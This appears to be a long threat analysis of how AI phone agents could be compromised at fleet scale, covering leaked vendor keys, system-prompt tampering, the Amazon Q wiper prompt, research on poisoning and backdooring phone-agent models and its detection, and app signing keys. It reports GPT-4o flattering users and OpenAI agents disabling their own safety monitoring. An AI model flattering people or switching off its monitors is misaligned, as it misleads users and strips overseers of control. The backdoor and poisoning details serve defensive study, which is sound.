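According to Phala's translation, the phone and ByteDance's cloud each prove their identity before they exchange data. They then agree on a one-time key to encrypt the request and destroy the key and the data afterwards. This protects the owner from anyone between the phone and the server, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network.

However, a model cannot find a button in an encrypted screenshot, so some part of the backend has to decrypt every one. An intruder there can read the screenshots and send commands back through the same encrypted channel. The phone accepts those commands because they come from ByteDance's server.

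Encryption still limits what an intruder can get. If ByteDance destroys the keys as it says it does, someone who recorded last month's traffic could not read it by breaking in today. An intruder who reached only an outer web server would not have the one-time key, which a separate security service holds. ByteDance also replaces account and device names with pseudonyms, which makes a particular person's screen harder to find but is little help against an intruder who wants every phone.

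Some information may also remain available after a task. Sacks describes a viral video, since removed, in which an owner of the first Doubao phone found that a bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. If the video was genuine, the balance had left the phone and passed through ByteDance's servers.

ByteDance has worked on the decryption problem. IT之家's *豆包手机助手通过泰尔实验室首批端云协同机密计算能力评测* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese state research institute gave Doubao its top grade for verifiable cloud computing, which is meant to let the phone confirm what software will decrypt its data.

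### Rabbit's keys

Rabbit's R1, a pocket assistant, showed in 2024 how much a device can depend on a few secret keys held by its vendor. 404 Media reported that the R1 was essentially an Android app that passed requests to other companies' services. Rabbit's software identified itself to those services with API keys, which work like passwords. On 16 May 2024, Rabbitude, a group of hobbyists who study the device, gained access to Rabbit's code and found several of these keys written into it.

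In *rabbit data breach*, published on 25 June, the group claimed that the keys let anyone read every response any R1 had ever given, alter the responses of all R1s, and "brick" (permanently disable) every device. The most powerful key was for ElevenLabs, the service that turned the R1's answers into speech.

Rabbit (2024) replied that an employee had leaked the code and that no customer data had been exposed. It accepted that someone with the ElevenLabs key could download answers in bulk, but said they would not learn who had asked or what the question was. It denied that the key could brick an R1, saying that misuse could temporarily disable voice responses but the device would otherwise keep working.

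Rabbit first revoked the four keys that Rabbitude had named, but mishandled one and interrupted the speech service, according to Rabbitude's *rabbit failed to properly reset all keys*. A fifth key, for sending email, still worked, which Rabbitude proved by emailing journalists from Rabbit's addresses. In July, after an outside audit, Rabbit said in *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security* that it had revoked every secret ever stored in the code.

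Rabbit also said that the incident "was not caused by a breach of our security systems", because an employee had leaked the keys. 404 Media replied in *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* that employee leaks are a common way for companies to be hacked. A Rabbitude member told the outlet that the group had taken no user data, but that malicious people with the same keys could have accessed things they should not.

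Both sides accept that one key could affect the voice of every R1, and this matters more than their dispute over bricking. Rabbit had more than 100,000 customers, according to the Rabbitude member. But the keys were for services such as speech, maps and email, and Rabbitude did not claim that the keys could make an R1 place orders or act in its owner's accounts. False answers on every device would have come closer to a fleet-scale compromise than a loss of voice, which would have been an outage.

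### The Comet dispute

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent and runs on ordinary computers. On 19 November 2025 the browser-security company SquareX reported in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that it had found an interface through which Comet's agent could run programs on the user's computer, outside the browser. The agent was part of a built-in extension that users could not see in the browser's list of extensions or switch off.

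Only pages on Perplexity's own site could communicate with the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX argued that anyone who compromised the site, or the right employee's account, could take control of users' computers. If SquareX was right, the interface could run a program without any decision by a model, which means Comet accepted direct commands.

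Perplexity called the report "entirely false" in a statement to TechRadar, quoted in *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. It said that repeating SquareX's demonstration required a person to turn on developer mode and install a malicious extension by hand. It also said that Comet asks for consent before setting up local tools and asks the user to confirm later commands. SquareX replied that it had installed the extension by hand to show the danger without attacking Perplexity, and that no request for permission ever appeared.

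The companies also disagree about how SquareX reported the problem. SquareX says it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity says it received a link to a document it could not open, asked for access and got no answer.

Shortly after SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. It later confirmed the change to Help Net Security and called it a precaution. SquareX said three outside researchers had reproduced the attack before the update.

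Outside specialists were calmer than SquareX but did not dismiss its concern. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the demonstrated attack had to clear "a significant bar" and was no cause for panic, but that it should not be possible to replace a core part of the browser, even in developer mode. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security was more worried by the design itself, and said in Hackread's *Comet Browser Flaw Lets Hidden API Run Commands on Users’ Devices* that a browser whose extensions can trigger actions in the operating system becomes "a privileged agent on the device". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no third-party tests or audits of Comet.

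SquareX never tried to break into Perplexity, so it did not prove that a break-in would have reached users' computers. But Perplexity's defence leaves that possibility open. The company told SecurityWeek (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*) that an attack that didn't rely on deceiving the user would need an employee with production access to swap in a bad extension. It told Help Net Security that any technology company faces the risk of someone tricking such an employee. That is true, but the consequences are much worse at a company whose software can run programs on all its users' machines.

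### Doublespeed's phone farm

The closest case to a fleet-scale compromise involves phones that no consumer was using. Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, runs AI-generated social media accounts from a "phone farm", a large collection of real phones that it controls remotely. In 2025 a hacker broke into its backend and could take control of more than 1,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. The hacker reported the flaw to Doublespeed on 31 October and still had access when the article appeared. Doublespeed did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, so the public account comes from the hacker.

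Wilkins, in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated "Influencers" on Instagram*, quotes the hacker as saying that the system showed which phones were in use, the TikTok account assigned to each, and the tasks waiting to run. It also had a link for controlling the phones through each "manager", a computer in charge of a group of them.

Someone later broke in again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investment firm the "antichrist", 404 Media reported in *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. The intruder was trying to use the power the first hacker had described.

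A phone farm is designed so that its backend controls the phones, and no owner is at each phone to approve a task or notice something odd. The Doublespeed case is therefore good evidence that one intrusion can reach many phones, but weak evidence about phones whose owners have to start each session.

### How fast an intruder could reach a fleet

If the server can start sessions, the time an intruder needs depends mainly on the vendor's computing capacity. Suppose a harmful task takes 20 steps of 5 seconds each, or 100 seconds in all, and the servers can run 100,000 sessions at once. The intruder can then finish with 1,000 phones per second, and a fleet of ten million takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. In general:

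Time = number of phones × steps per task × seconds per step ÷ sessions at once

The fleet and the capacity are hypothetical but consistent with each other. If each of ten million owners asked for five 100-second tasks a day, the servers would run about 58,000 sessions at once on average, and the vendor would need more capacity for busy hours. The step length matches the slower end of the range in the Doubao teardown. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

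| Assumptions for ten million phones | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 20 steps of 5 seconds, 100,000 sessions at once | About 2.8 hours |
| 20 steps of 3 seconds, 100,000 sessions at once | About 1.7 hours |
| 5 steps of 5 seconds, 100,000 sessions at once | About 42 minutes |
| 20 steps of 5 seconds, 10,000 sessions at once | About 28 hours |
| Direct commands, sent to 100,000 phones per second | 100 seconds |

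Direct commands are much faster because the server does not have to process screenshots. At the sizes reported in the teardown, 20 screenshots from each of ten million phones total about 50 terabytes. Sending each phone a one-kilobyte command takes 10 gigabytes, about one five-thousandth as much.

The calculation assumes that every phone is online and that every session succeeds. Phones that are switched off would be out of reach until they reconnected, and some apps would require a fingerprint or block the agent. The intruder would also have to use the backend's entire capacity, so owners' tasks would slow down or fail, and the vendor might notice that before it noticed the attack.

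The most important assumption is that phones accept sessions started by the server. If they accept only sessions started by users, the intruder has to wait for each owner to start a task. Suppose two million of the ten million owners start one task a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. In 2.8 hours the intruder could interfere with about 230,000 phones instead of ten million. User confirmation would reduce that number further if the phone itself enforced it.

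Rabbitude had Rabbit's keys for about 40 days before Rabbit began to replace them, and the hacker who broke into Doublespeed still had access after reporting the flaw. Both were trying to expose a weakness and did little that would attract attention, so a mass attack would probably be noticed much sooner. But in the 2.8-hour example, a vendor that shut down its backend after half an hour would already have lost control of 1.8 million phones.

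## Changes to the model and its instructions

An intruder who changes the model, or the instructions it follows, can have the vendor's own servers send commands to the phones, whereas one who controls phones from the backend has to keep sending the commands. The phones keep sending screenshots and carrying out the actions they receive, and no software on them changes.

### What a vendor can change without touching the phones

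Four things on the servers shape how an agent behaves. The harmful changes in the table are hypothetical.

| What changes | What it is | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds | A new model favours one shop whenever it buys something |
| System prompt | The vendor's standing instructions, which the model receives before the owner's request | A new line tells the agent not to ask before buying |
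| Setting | A value in the software around the model | The price above which the agent asks for confirmation rises from zero to $500 |
| Tool description | A short text that tells the model what a tool does and when to use it | The text for the messaging tool no longer tells the model to ask before sending |

New weights require a training run. Someone with the right access could edit any of the other three in minutes, and the edit could take effect on every phone when it starts its next task.

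An app update is easier to check than a change to the model or prompt on a server. Before Android installs an update, it confirms that the update has the same developer's signature as the version already on the phone. A signature does not prove that the new version is harmless, but an intruder needs the developer's signing key to produce one, and outsiders can examine the copy installed on each phone. A change on the server gives the phone no signature to check and leaves no copy to examine. The phone receives only an instruction to tap a point on the screen, and it cannot check whether last week's model would have given the same instruction. The verifiable cloud computing for which ByteDance received a top grade would help only if it covered the model's weights and prompt as well as the software around them.

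A changed model is still subject to the phone's rules about who can start a session.

### Three changes that reached many users

The best-documented cases involve two chatbots and a coding assistant. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

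xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts and that it had reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

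The change could affect anyone who asked Grok a question on X, though xAI gave no count. Grok put political propaganda in replies to people who had not asked about politics. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so far off topic, and a subtler instruction might have lasted longer. Grok also questioned the accepted Holocaust death toll, and xAI did not say whether the same change caused this. The company later published Grok's prompts, so outsiders can read the official version but cannot confirm that the servers use it.

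The fault in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, came from OpenAI's own training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

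Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million, though not all of them would have used it during those days. OpenAI acknowledged risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, but did not report how many people were harmed.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. OpenAI believes the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up.

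In July 2025 someone put a malicious prompt into the VS Code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The prompt was designed to wipe data but never took effect. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) blames an access token that gave too much access to GitHub, which hosts the extension's source code. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

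The person who claimed responsibility said the attack began on 13 July, and the compromised Amazon Q extension was released on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published its notice on 23 July. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total is not a count of those who received the bad version. AWS found that the code did not run because of a syntax error and changed nothing on customers' systems. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reported that the hacker wanted to warn users about Amazon's security.

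The prompt went out through Amazon's own release process, so checking where the extension came from would not have caught it. Amazon withdrew the version but had to ask customers to replace the copies they already had, whereas OpenAI could restore its old model for everyone without their help. Once a vendor knows about an intruder's change on its servers, it can undo the change as quickly as the intruder made it.

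A fault in a phone agent may take longer to notice. Users of Grok and ChatGPT could read the odd answers, but the owner of a phone agent may see only the result of a task. An owner whose agent books a more expensive taxi may assume that no cheaper one was available. OpenAI made its first repair two days after it finished its release. If owners start two million tasks a day, a fault that lasts that long would affect about four million tasks.

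### Backdoors in a model's weights

Anyone with access to a system prompt can read what it tells the model to do. Nobody can read weights that way, so they are a better place to hide a change. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers measure backdoors by two rates:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour.
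- The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway.

The attacker wants the first to be 100% and the second to be zero.

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. This may not require access to the vendor, because developers train models on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random text followed a trigger, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

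Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. At the percentage that worked on the smallest model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

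The team also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although the researchers note that this route is less well studied.

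A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would be of little use to someone who wanted to control phones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, and they left the study of backdoors in agents to future work. They also trained a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

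### Backdoors in phone agents

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, put backdoors into models that operate phones. They assumed the attacker was the company supplying the model or a platform that trained it for others. The trigger combined a certain kind of request with an event during the task, such as an earlier step. The agent then added one malicious action, such as leaking private data, and completed the owner's task as usual.

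The agent took the malicious action in 99.7% of triggered cases on average and remained almost as good at ordinary work. It chose exactly the right action at 72.3% of steps on one set of tasks, compared with 72.5% for the original model, and at 59.3% on a harder set, compared with 61.0%. However, the attack worked poorly when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, and needed about 5% to succeed more than 90% of the time. Poisoning that much data would be easy for a dishonest supplier but not possible for someone planting documents on the web.

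*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the app icons in notifications as triggers, so an attacker with a victim's contact details could activate the backdoor by sending an ordinary message. With three triggers, each linked to a different action, the attack succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the agent.

These agents were much weaker than current products. They worked on recorded screens instead of live phones, and even before the poisoning they completed at most 12% of whole tasks. When the researchers added more triggers, 11% to 25% of harmless notifications also set off an action. An agent that misfired so often would soon attract complaints.

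Both teams then tried to remove their own backdoors. The table shows how often the triggered agent still performed the attacker's action.

| Defence | Cheng and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.2% |
| More training on clean examples | 80.6% | 86.4% |
| Pruning parts of the model, then retraining it | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| Self-reflection, in which the agent reviews its own choice | 22.1% | Not tested |

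Self-reflection did best, but the agent still chose the malicious type of action 87.5% of the time. It usually got the details wrong, such as what to send or where.

### Whether a vendor would remove or find a backdoor

A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model usually trains that model further, which may accidentally erase a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three models a backdoor that worked every time, then trained them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor's success rate fell to between 7% and 20%. Further training by trial and error left the rate almost unchanged.

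A backdoor that works 8% of the time can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker could strengthen a backdoor in advance. After all the vendor's training, the strengthened version still worked 76% of the time on one model, compared with 22% and 36% on the other two.

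The largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers poisoned it and 6.7% afterwards. This result is more reassuring, because a vendor that tested the model before building on it would notice the drop or choose a better model.

Deliberate removal may work better than ordinary training. A defender who does not know the trigger can add a second, harmless backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the original disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this 115 times on an eight-billion-parameter model. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the training that followed removed almost all the rest. The method was somewhat less thorough when the model had several hidden backdoors.

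Detection is less advanced. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. The scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples that it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same idea on a different backdoor and found that only one of 512 samples from the model was related to that backdoor.

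In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare detection methods, and no method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour the defender was worried about. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. The method would do worse in practice, because the researchers made sure the real trigger was on the list.

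In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, but in 0 out of 16 when the attacker had adapted to the method.

These methods search for triggers made of text, so they would not find an icon in a screenshot without considerable changes. Outsiders also cannot use the methods that examine the weights to check a closed model such as Gemini, because only Google has its weights.

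### How useful a changed model would be to an attacker

Stealing money through an app takes many steps. Both phone-agent studies measured success one step at a time, so neither shows that a backdoored agent could complete a long malicious task. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step theft succeeds only 12% of the time. At 99.7% per step, it succeeds 94% of the time. Even the 12% rate would mean 1.2 million thefts across ten million phones, but the failed attempts would probably alert the vendor and the banks long before the total got that high.

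A changed model has a large advantage over most malicious software because it can use the permissions the agent already has. A bank would see its own app running on the customer's usual phone, and the vendor's records would show an agent doing a task.

Whether this gives the attacker useful control depends on which part they change. A new system prompt can affect the whole fleet within minutes and uses all the model's normal skill, but the vendor can read it and reverse it just as fast. A backdoor is much harder to find and remains after the intruder has lost access, but most triggers have to reach each phone separately. A date is an exception because every phone reaches it at once. Hughes and colleagues tested a trigger phrase that states the year, but only on models that produce text.

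For a sudden attack on a whole fleet, the prompt and settings are a more realistic target than the model itself. In the Grok incident, one unauthorised edit reached the public, while nobody has shown a backdoor taking control of a commercial phone agent. A backdoor is better suited to an attacker who can wait, or who wants only certain victims.

### Faults that need no attacker

The phones in a fleet normally share a model, so a bad habit from training, like GPT-4o's flattery, reaches every owner at once. Agents can also undermine a vendor's safeguards with no attacker involved. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain why, or say whether the agents were overzealous or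 inclined to avoid monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Testing catches common faults more easily than rare ones. If a fault appears in a fraction q of tasks, the chance that n independent test tasks all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault in one task out of 10,000, a vendor that runs 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At two million tasks a day, the released agent would go wrong about 200 times daily. Those failures are too few to be a fleet-scale compromise, and the vendor might mistake the complaints for unrelated errors.

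The formula applies only if tests resemble real use. Suppose the fault appears only when a popular shopping app moves its "buy" button. The vendor would not find the fault before the redesign, however many tests it ran. Afterwards, the agent could start placing unwanted orders on every phone whose owner used it to shop in that app.

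## Signing keys and software updates

An intruder on the vendor's servers can change what a phone agent decides, but the software that takes screenshots and performs taps is on the phone. To replace that software, the intruder normally needs the vendor's signing key, a secret the vendor uses to mark software as its own so that phones accept it.

### How a signature works

Signing keys come in pairs. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a certificate, a small file that also names the owner. To sign a release, the vendor's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint and combines the fingerprint with the private key. Changing a single character of the release would change the fingerprint. The resulting signature can be produced only with the private key and checked by anyone who has the public key.

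A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the vendor meant to sign it.

### How Android checks an update

According to Google's *How app updates work*, Android accepts an update only if it has the same application ID as the installed app, a version number at least as high, and either the same signing certificate or proof that the old key authorised the new one. To install an app that fails these checks, the owner must first remove the existing app, which erases its data.

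Android developers generate their own signing certificates without anyone's permission, according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and documentation. No outside authority checks that a certificate belongs to the company it names. The phone only compares an update's certificate with the one it already has. This stops an outsider from replacing the app, but it also means that no certificate authority can cancel a stolen key.

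App keys last a long time. Apps could not change their keys before Android 9, so OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0003*, a guide for security testers, recommends certificates valid for 25 years or more. Since Android 9, a developer can change keys by signing the new key's certificate with the old key. As the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3* describes, the update contains the whole chain, in which each key signs the next one's certificate. Once a phone has installed a version with the new key, it should reject updates signed only with the old one.

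A separate chain of keys protects the operating system when the phone starts. NCC Group's *On almost signing Android builds* explains that the bootloader, which starts the operating system, verifies a small file called vbmeta. That file contains the information needed to check the parts of storage that hold the system. App updates are stored outside those parts, so the start-up check would not catch a forged update to an agent.

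Some phone makers have undermined these checks without losing a key. Android's sample code includes test keys that anyone can download, and makers are supposed to replace them before selling phones. NCC Group found makers that had secured the bootloader but left a test key in place for the rest of the operating system. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-45779* records another test-key flaw that could give an attacker higher privileges without any action by the user. The phone maker Fairphone announced a fix in January 2024.

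### What a thief gains from each key

| Stolen key | What the thief could sign | What the thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent app's key | An update that takes over the agent and its permissions | A way to deliver the update |
| Phone maker's platform key | Apps that can receive signature permissions on that maker's phones | A way to deliver the app and, since Android 15, a way around new limits |
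| Operating-system update key | A system update that the phone's updater accepts | A way to deliver it, and a system that passes the start-up check |
| Login-token key | False proof of identity for the vendor's servers | Servers that accept it and have something worth reaching |

The agent app's signing key is probably the most useful one for an attacker trying to compromise many phones at once. A forged update signed with Google's key would match Android's list of certificates allowed to use Gemini's session system on Google, Samsung and Motorola phones. Android's permission dialogs would still apply.

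The platform key signs the core "android" application, which holds system permissions, and other apps with the same signature can request the same access. Someone who stole the key could use it only against phones that rely on it, but those phones would not need to have an agent installed. Doubao and Honor's YOYO both rely on signature permissions, according to Zou and colleagues. Doubao's AutoAction component has `INJECT_EVENTS`, which under Android's rules implies that it carries the phone maker's signature.

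Neither ZTE nor ByteDance has disclosed whether ZTE signs each release of AutoAction itself or ByteDance can use the signing key directly. An intruder at ByteDance would have to get a malicious version past ZTE only if ZTE does the signing.

The operating-system update key signs system updates. Before installing one, Android checks the package against public keys stored in the main system, and the phone's recovery mode has its own copy of those keys, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release*. A thief with only the update key could get an altered update past that check. But if the maker uses a different key for the start-up chain, the phone should refuse to run the altered system, so the attack would at worst cause an outage.

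A stolen key for signing login tokens lets the thief pose as other users, and perhaps as employees, to any server that accepts the tokens. It does not directly put software on phones. For an agent vendor, the damage would depend on whether those accounts can, for example, read past tasks or start new ones.

### Keys and delivery channels

Someone who steals a signing key still needs a way to deliver software to phones, such as the vendor's update server, its app store account or a fake download page. An intruder who controls the update server but lacks the key can't install software through it, because phones will reject the files. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders avoided both obstacles by altering the software before the company signed and shipped it.

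According to Google's guide, nothing built into Android prevents a different installer from updating an app if the certificate matches and the version number is high enough. Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could therefore distribute a malicious update through another store or a download link, but few channels reach millions of phones. Fake downloads would trick owners a few at a time, while the vendor's own channel could update most of the fleet within days.

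App stores can reduce the danger of a stolen key by holding developers' signing keys for them. In the system Google (2017) described for its Play store, the developer signs each release with an "upload key", which Google uses to confirm who sent it. Google then removes that signature and signs the app with the key that phones check. If a developer loses the upload key or someone steals it, Google can verify the developer's identity and issue a replacement, and the app updates as usual.

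A thief who stole only the upload key could not sign anything phones accept. This protection depends on the developer keeping the upload key separate from the app signing key, as Google's *Sign your app* advises. A developer who enrols an existing app without creating an upload key continues to sign releases with the app signing key, whose signature phones accept.

But Google now holds the signing keys for apps from many companies and also runs the channel that delivers them. An intruder deep inside that system could control both the keys and the channel for agents that otherwise have nothing in common. In the earlier calculation, a store that holds keys probably lowers p, each vendor's chance of a compromise, while raising r, the correlation between compromises. This may be a good exchange for a start-up with weak security. It changes little for Gemini, because Google already controls both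 the key and the store.

A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a different key in each store, which Google's guide mentions as an option. The stolen key would then work only on phones that got the app from one store, but owners who wanted to change stores would have to delete the app and its data.

### The platform keys that leaked in 2022

On 11 November 2022, Łukasz Siewierski of Google's Android security team filed a report listing ten platform certificates that someone had used to sign malware. Google published it on 30 November, according to Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022). Certificates are public, so whoever signed the malware must have had access to the matching private keys. Rapid7 wrote that the source of the leak was unknown.

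Schneier on Security's *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (2022) lists Samsung, LG, the chipmaker MediaTek and the smaller makers Revoview and Szroco as owners of the leaked keys. Malware signed with one of these keys could get system privileges without asking the phone's owner. In a report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, Google told the affected companies to replace their platform certificates. According to the aggregator PUPUWEB's *Android platform certificates stolen used sign malicious apps*, Google said the companies had taken protective measures, and Samsung said it knew of no resulting security incidents.

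The case shows that phone makers can lose control of their most powerful app-signing keys and that criminals will use them. It is weak evidence about how many phones such a leak could affect, because Google listed malware samples, not infected phones, and the malware still had to be installed on each phone.

Android 15 later reduced what a leaked platform key can do. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist*, makers can now list which apps outside the system image may receive the system's signature permissions, and Android treats any unlisted app as if it lacked the maker's signature. Android also refuses to install an unlisted app that tries to share the system's user ID, and with it the system's access, according to the project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist*.

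The limits affect legitimate software too. 42Gears, which sells remote-management tools, warned customers that its platform-signed components would lose permissions on Android 15 unless phone makers listed them. It recommended postponing the upgrade.

However, the limits do not cover preinstalled apps, which automatically keep all their signature permissions, according to Zhang's note accompanying the code change, *Add signature permission allowlist*. The change therefore blocks a new malicious app signed with a leaked key, but it would probably not stop a forged update to an agent built into the phone.

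### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's login key

A login token is a small file that a server issues after a user signs in, so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every request. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, wrote the main public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

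Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant that it also worked for company and government accounts. The key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

The group used this access sparingly. It entered the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. Microsoft believes that the group chose its targets carefully to avoid detection. The small number of victims therefore does not show how many people the key could have affected if the thief had wanted to cause widespread damage.

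The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. It noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known intrusion, using a detection rule its staff had written and detailed logs it paid extra for. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. In March 2024 it corrected this explanation because it had not found such a file containing the key. The board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

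Replacing keys regularly would have limited the damage. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. The board found that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand or had finished automating the process.

Other cloud companies had further protection. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged token that has a valid signature but no matching entry. An agent vendor could likewise reject any command for which it has no record of an owner's request.

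Microsoft has since changed much of this. In September 2024 it announced that it had moved its token-signing keys into hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key, and that the keys were replaced automatically, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). By the November 2025 progress report, it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for its business login service to protected computing environments and divided many keys so that each covers less, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

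Storing a signing key in a hardware module makes it much harder for an intruder to copy the key and use it elsewhere for years. An intruder who controls the signing service can still sign with the module until the vendor removes them.

### Two key replacements at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice within about six weeks. On 31 March 2026 attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the certificate for ChatGPT, the browser Atlas and the coding agent Codex.

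OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to copy the signing material, partly because of when it ran, but replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed a configuration that accepted any version with a certain label, without requiring an exact version or a waiting period for new releases. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from Axios, the news outlet that shares the library's name, notes that attackers with a stolen certificate could have made fake OpenAI apps that devices would accept as real.

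In the second incident, malware in another library, TanStack, infected two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories they could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the repositories contained signing certificates, that the incident affected the company's keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, and that OpenAI was re-signing all its apps with new certificates. After April, the company had begun introducing protections that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two computers did not have them yet.

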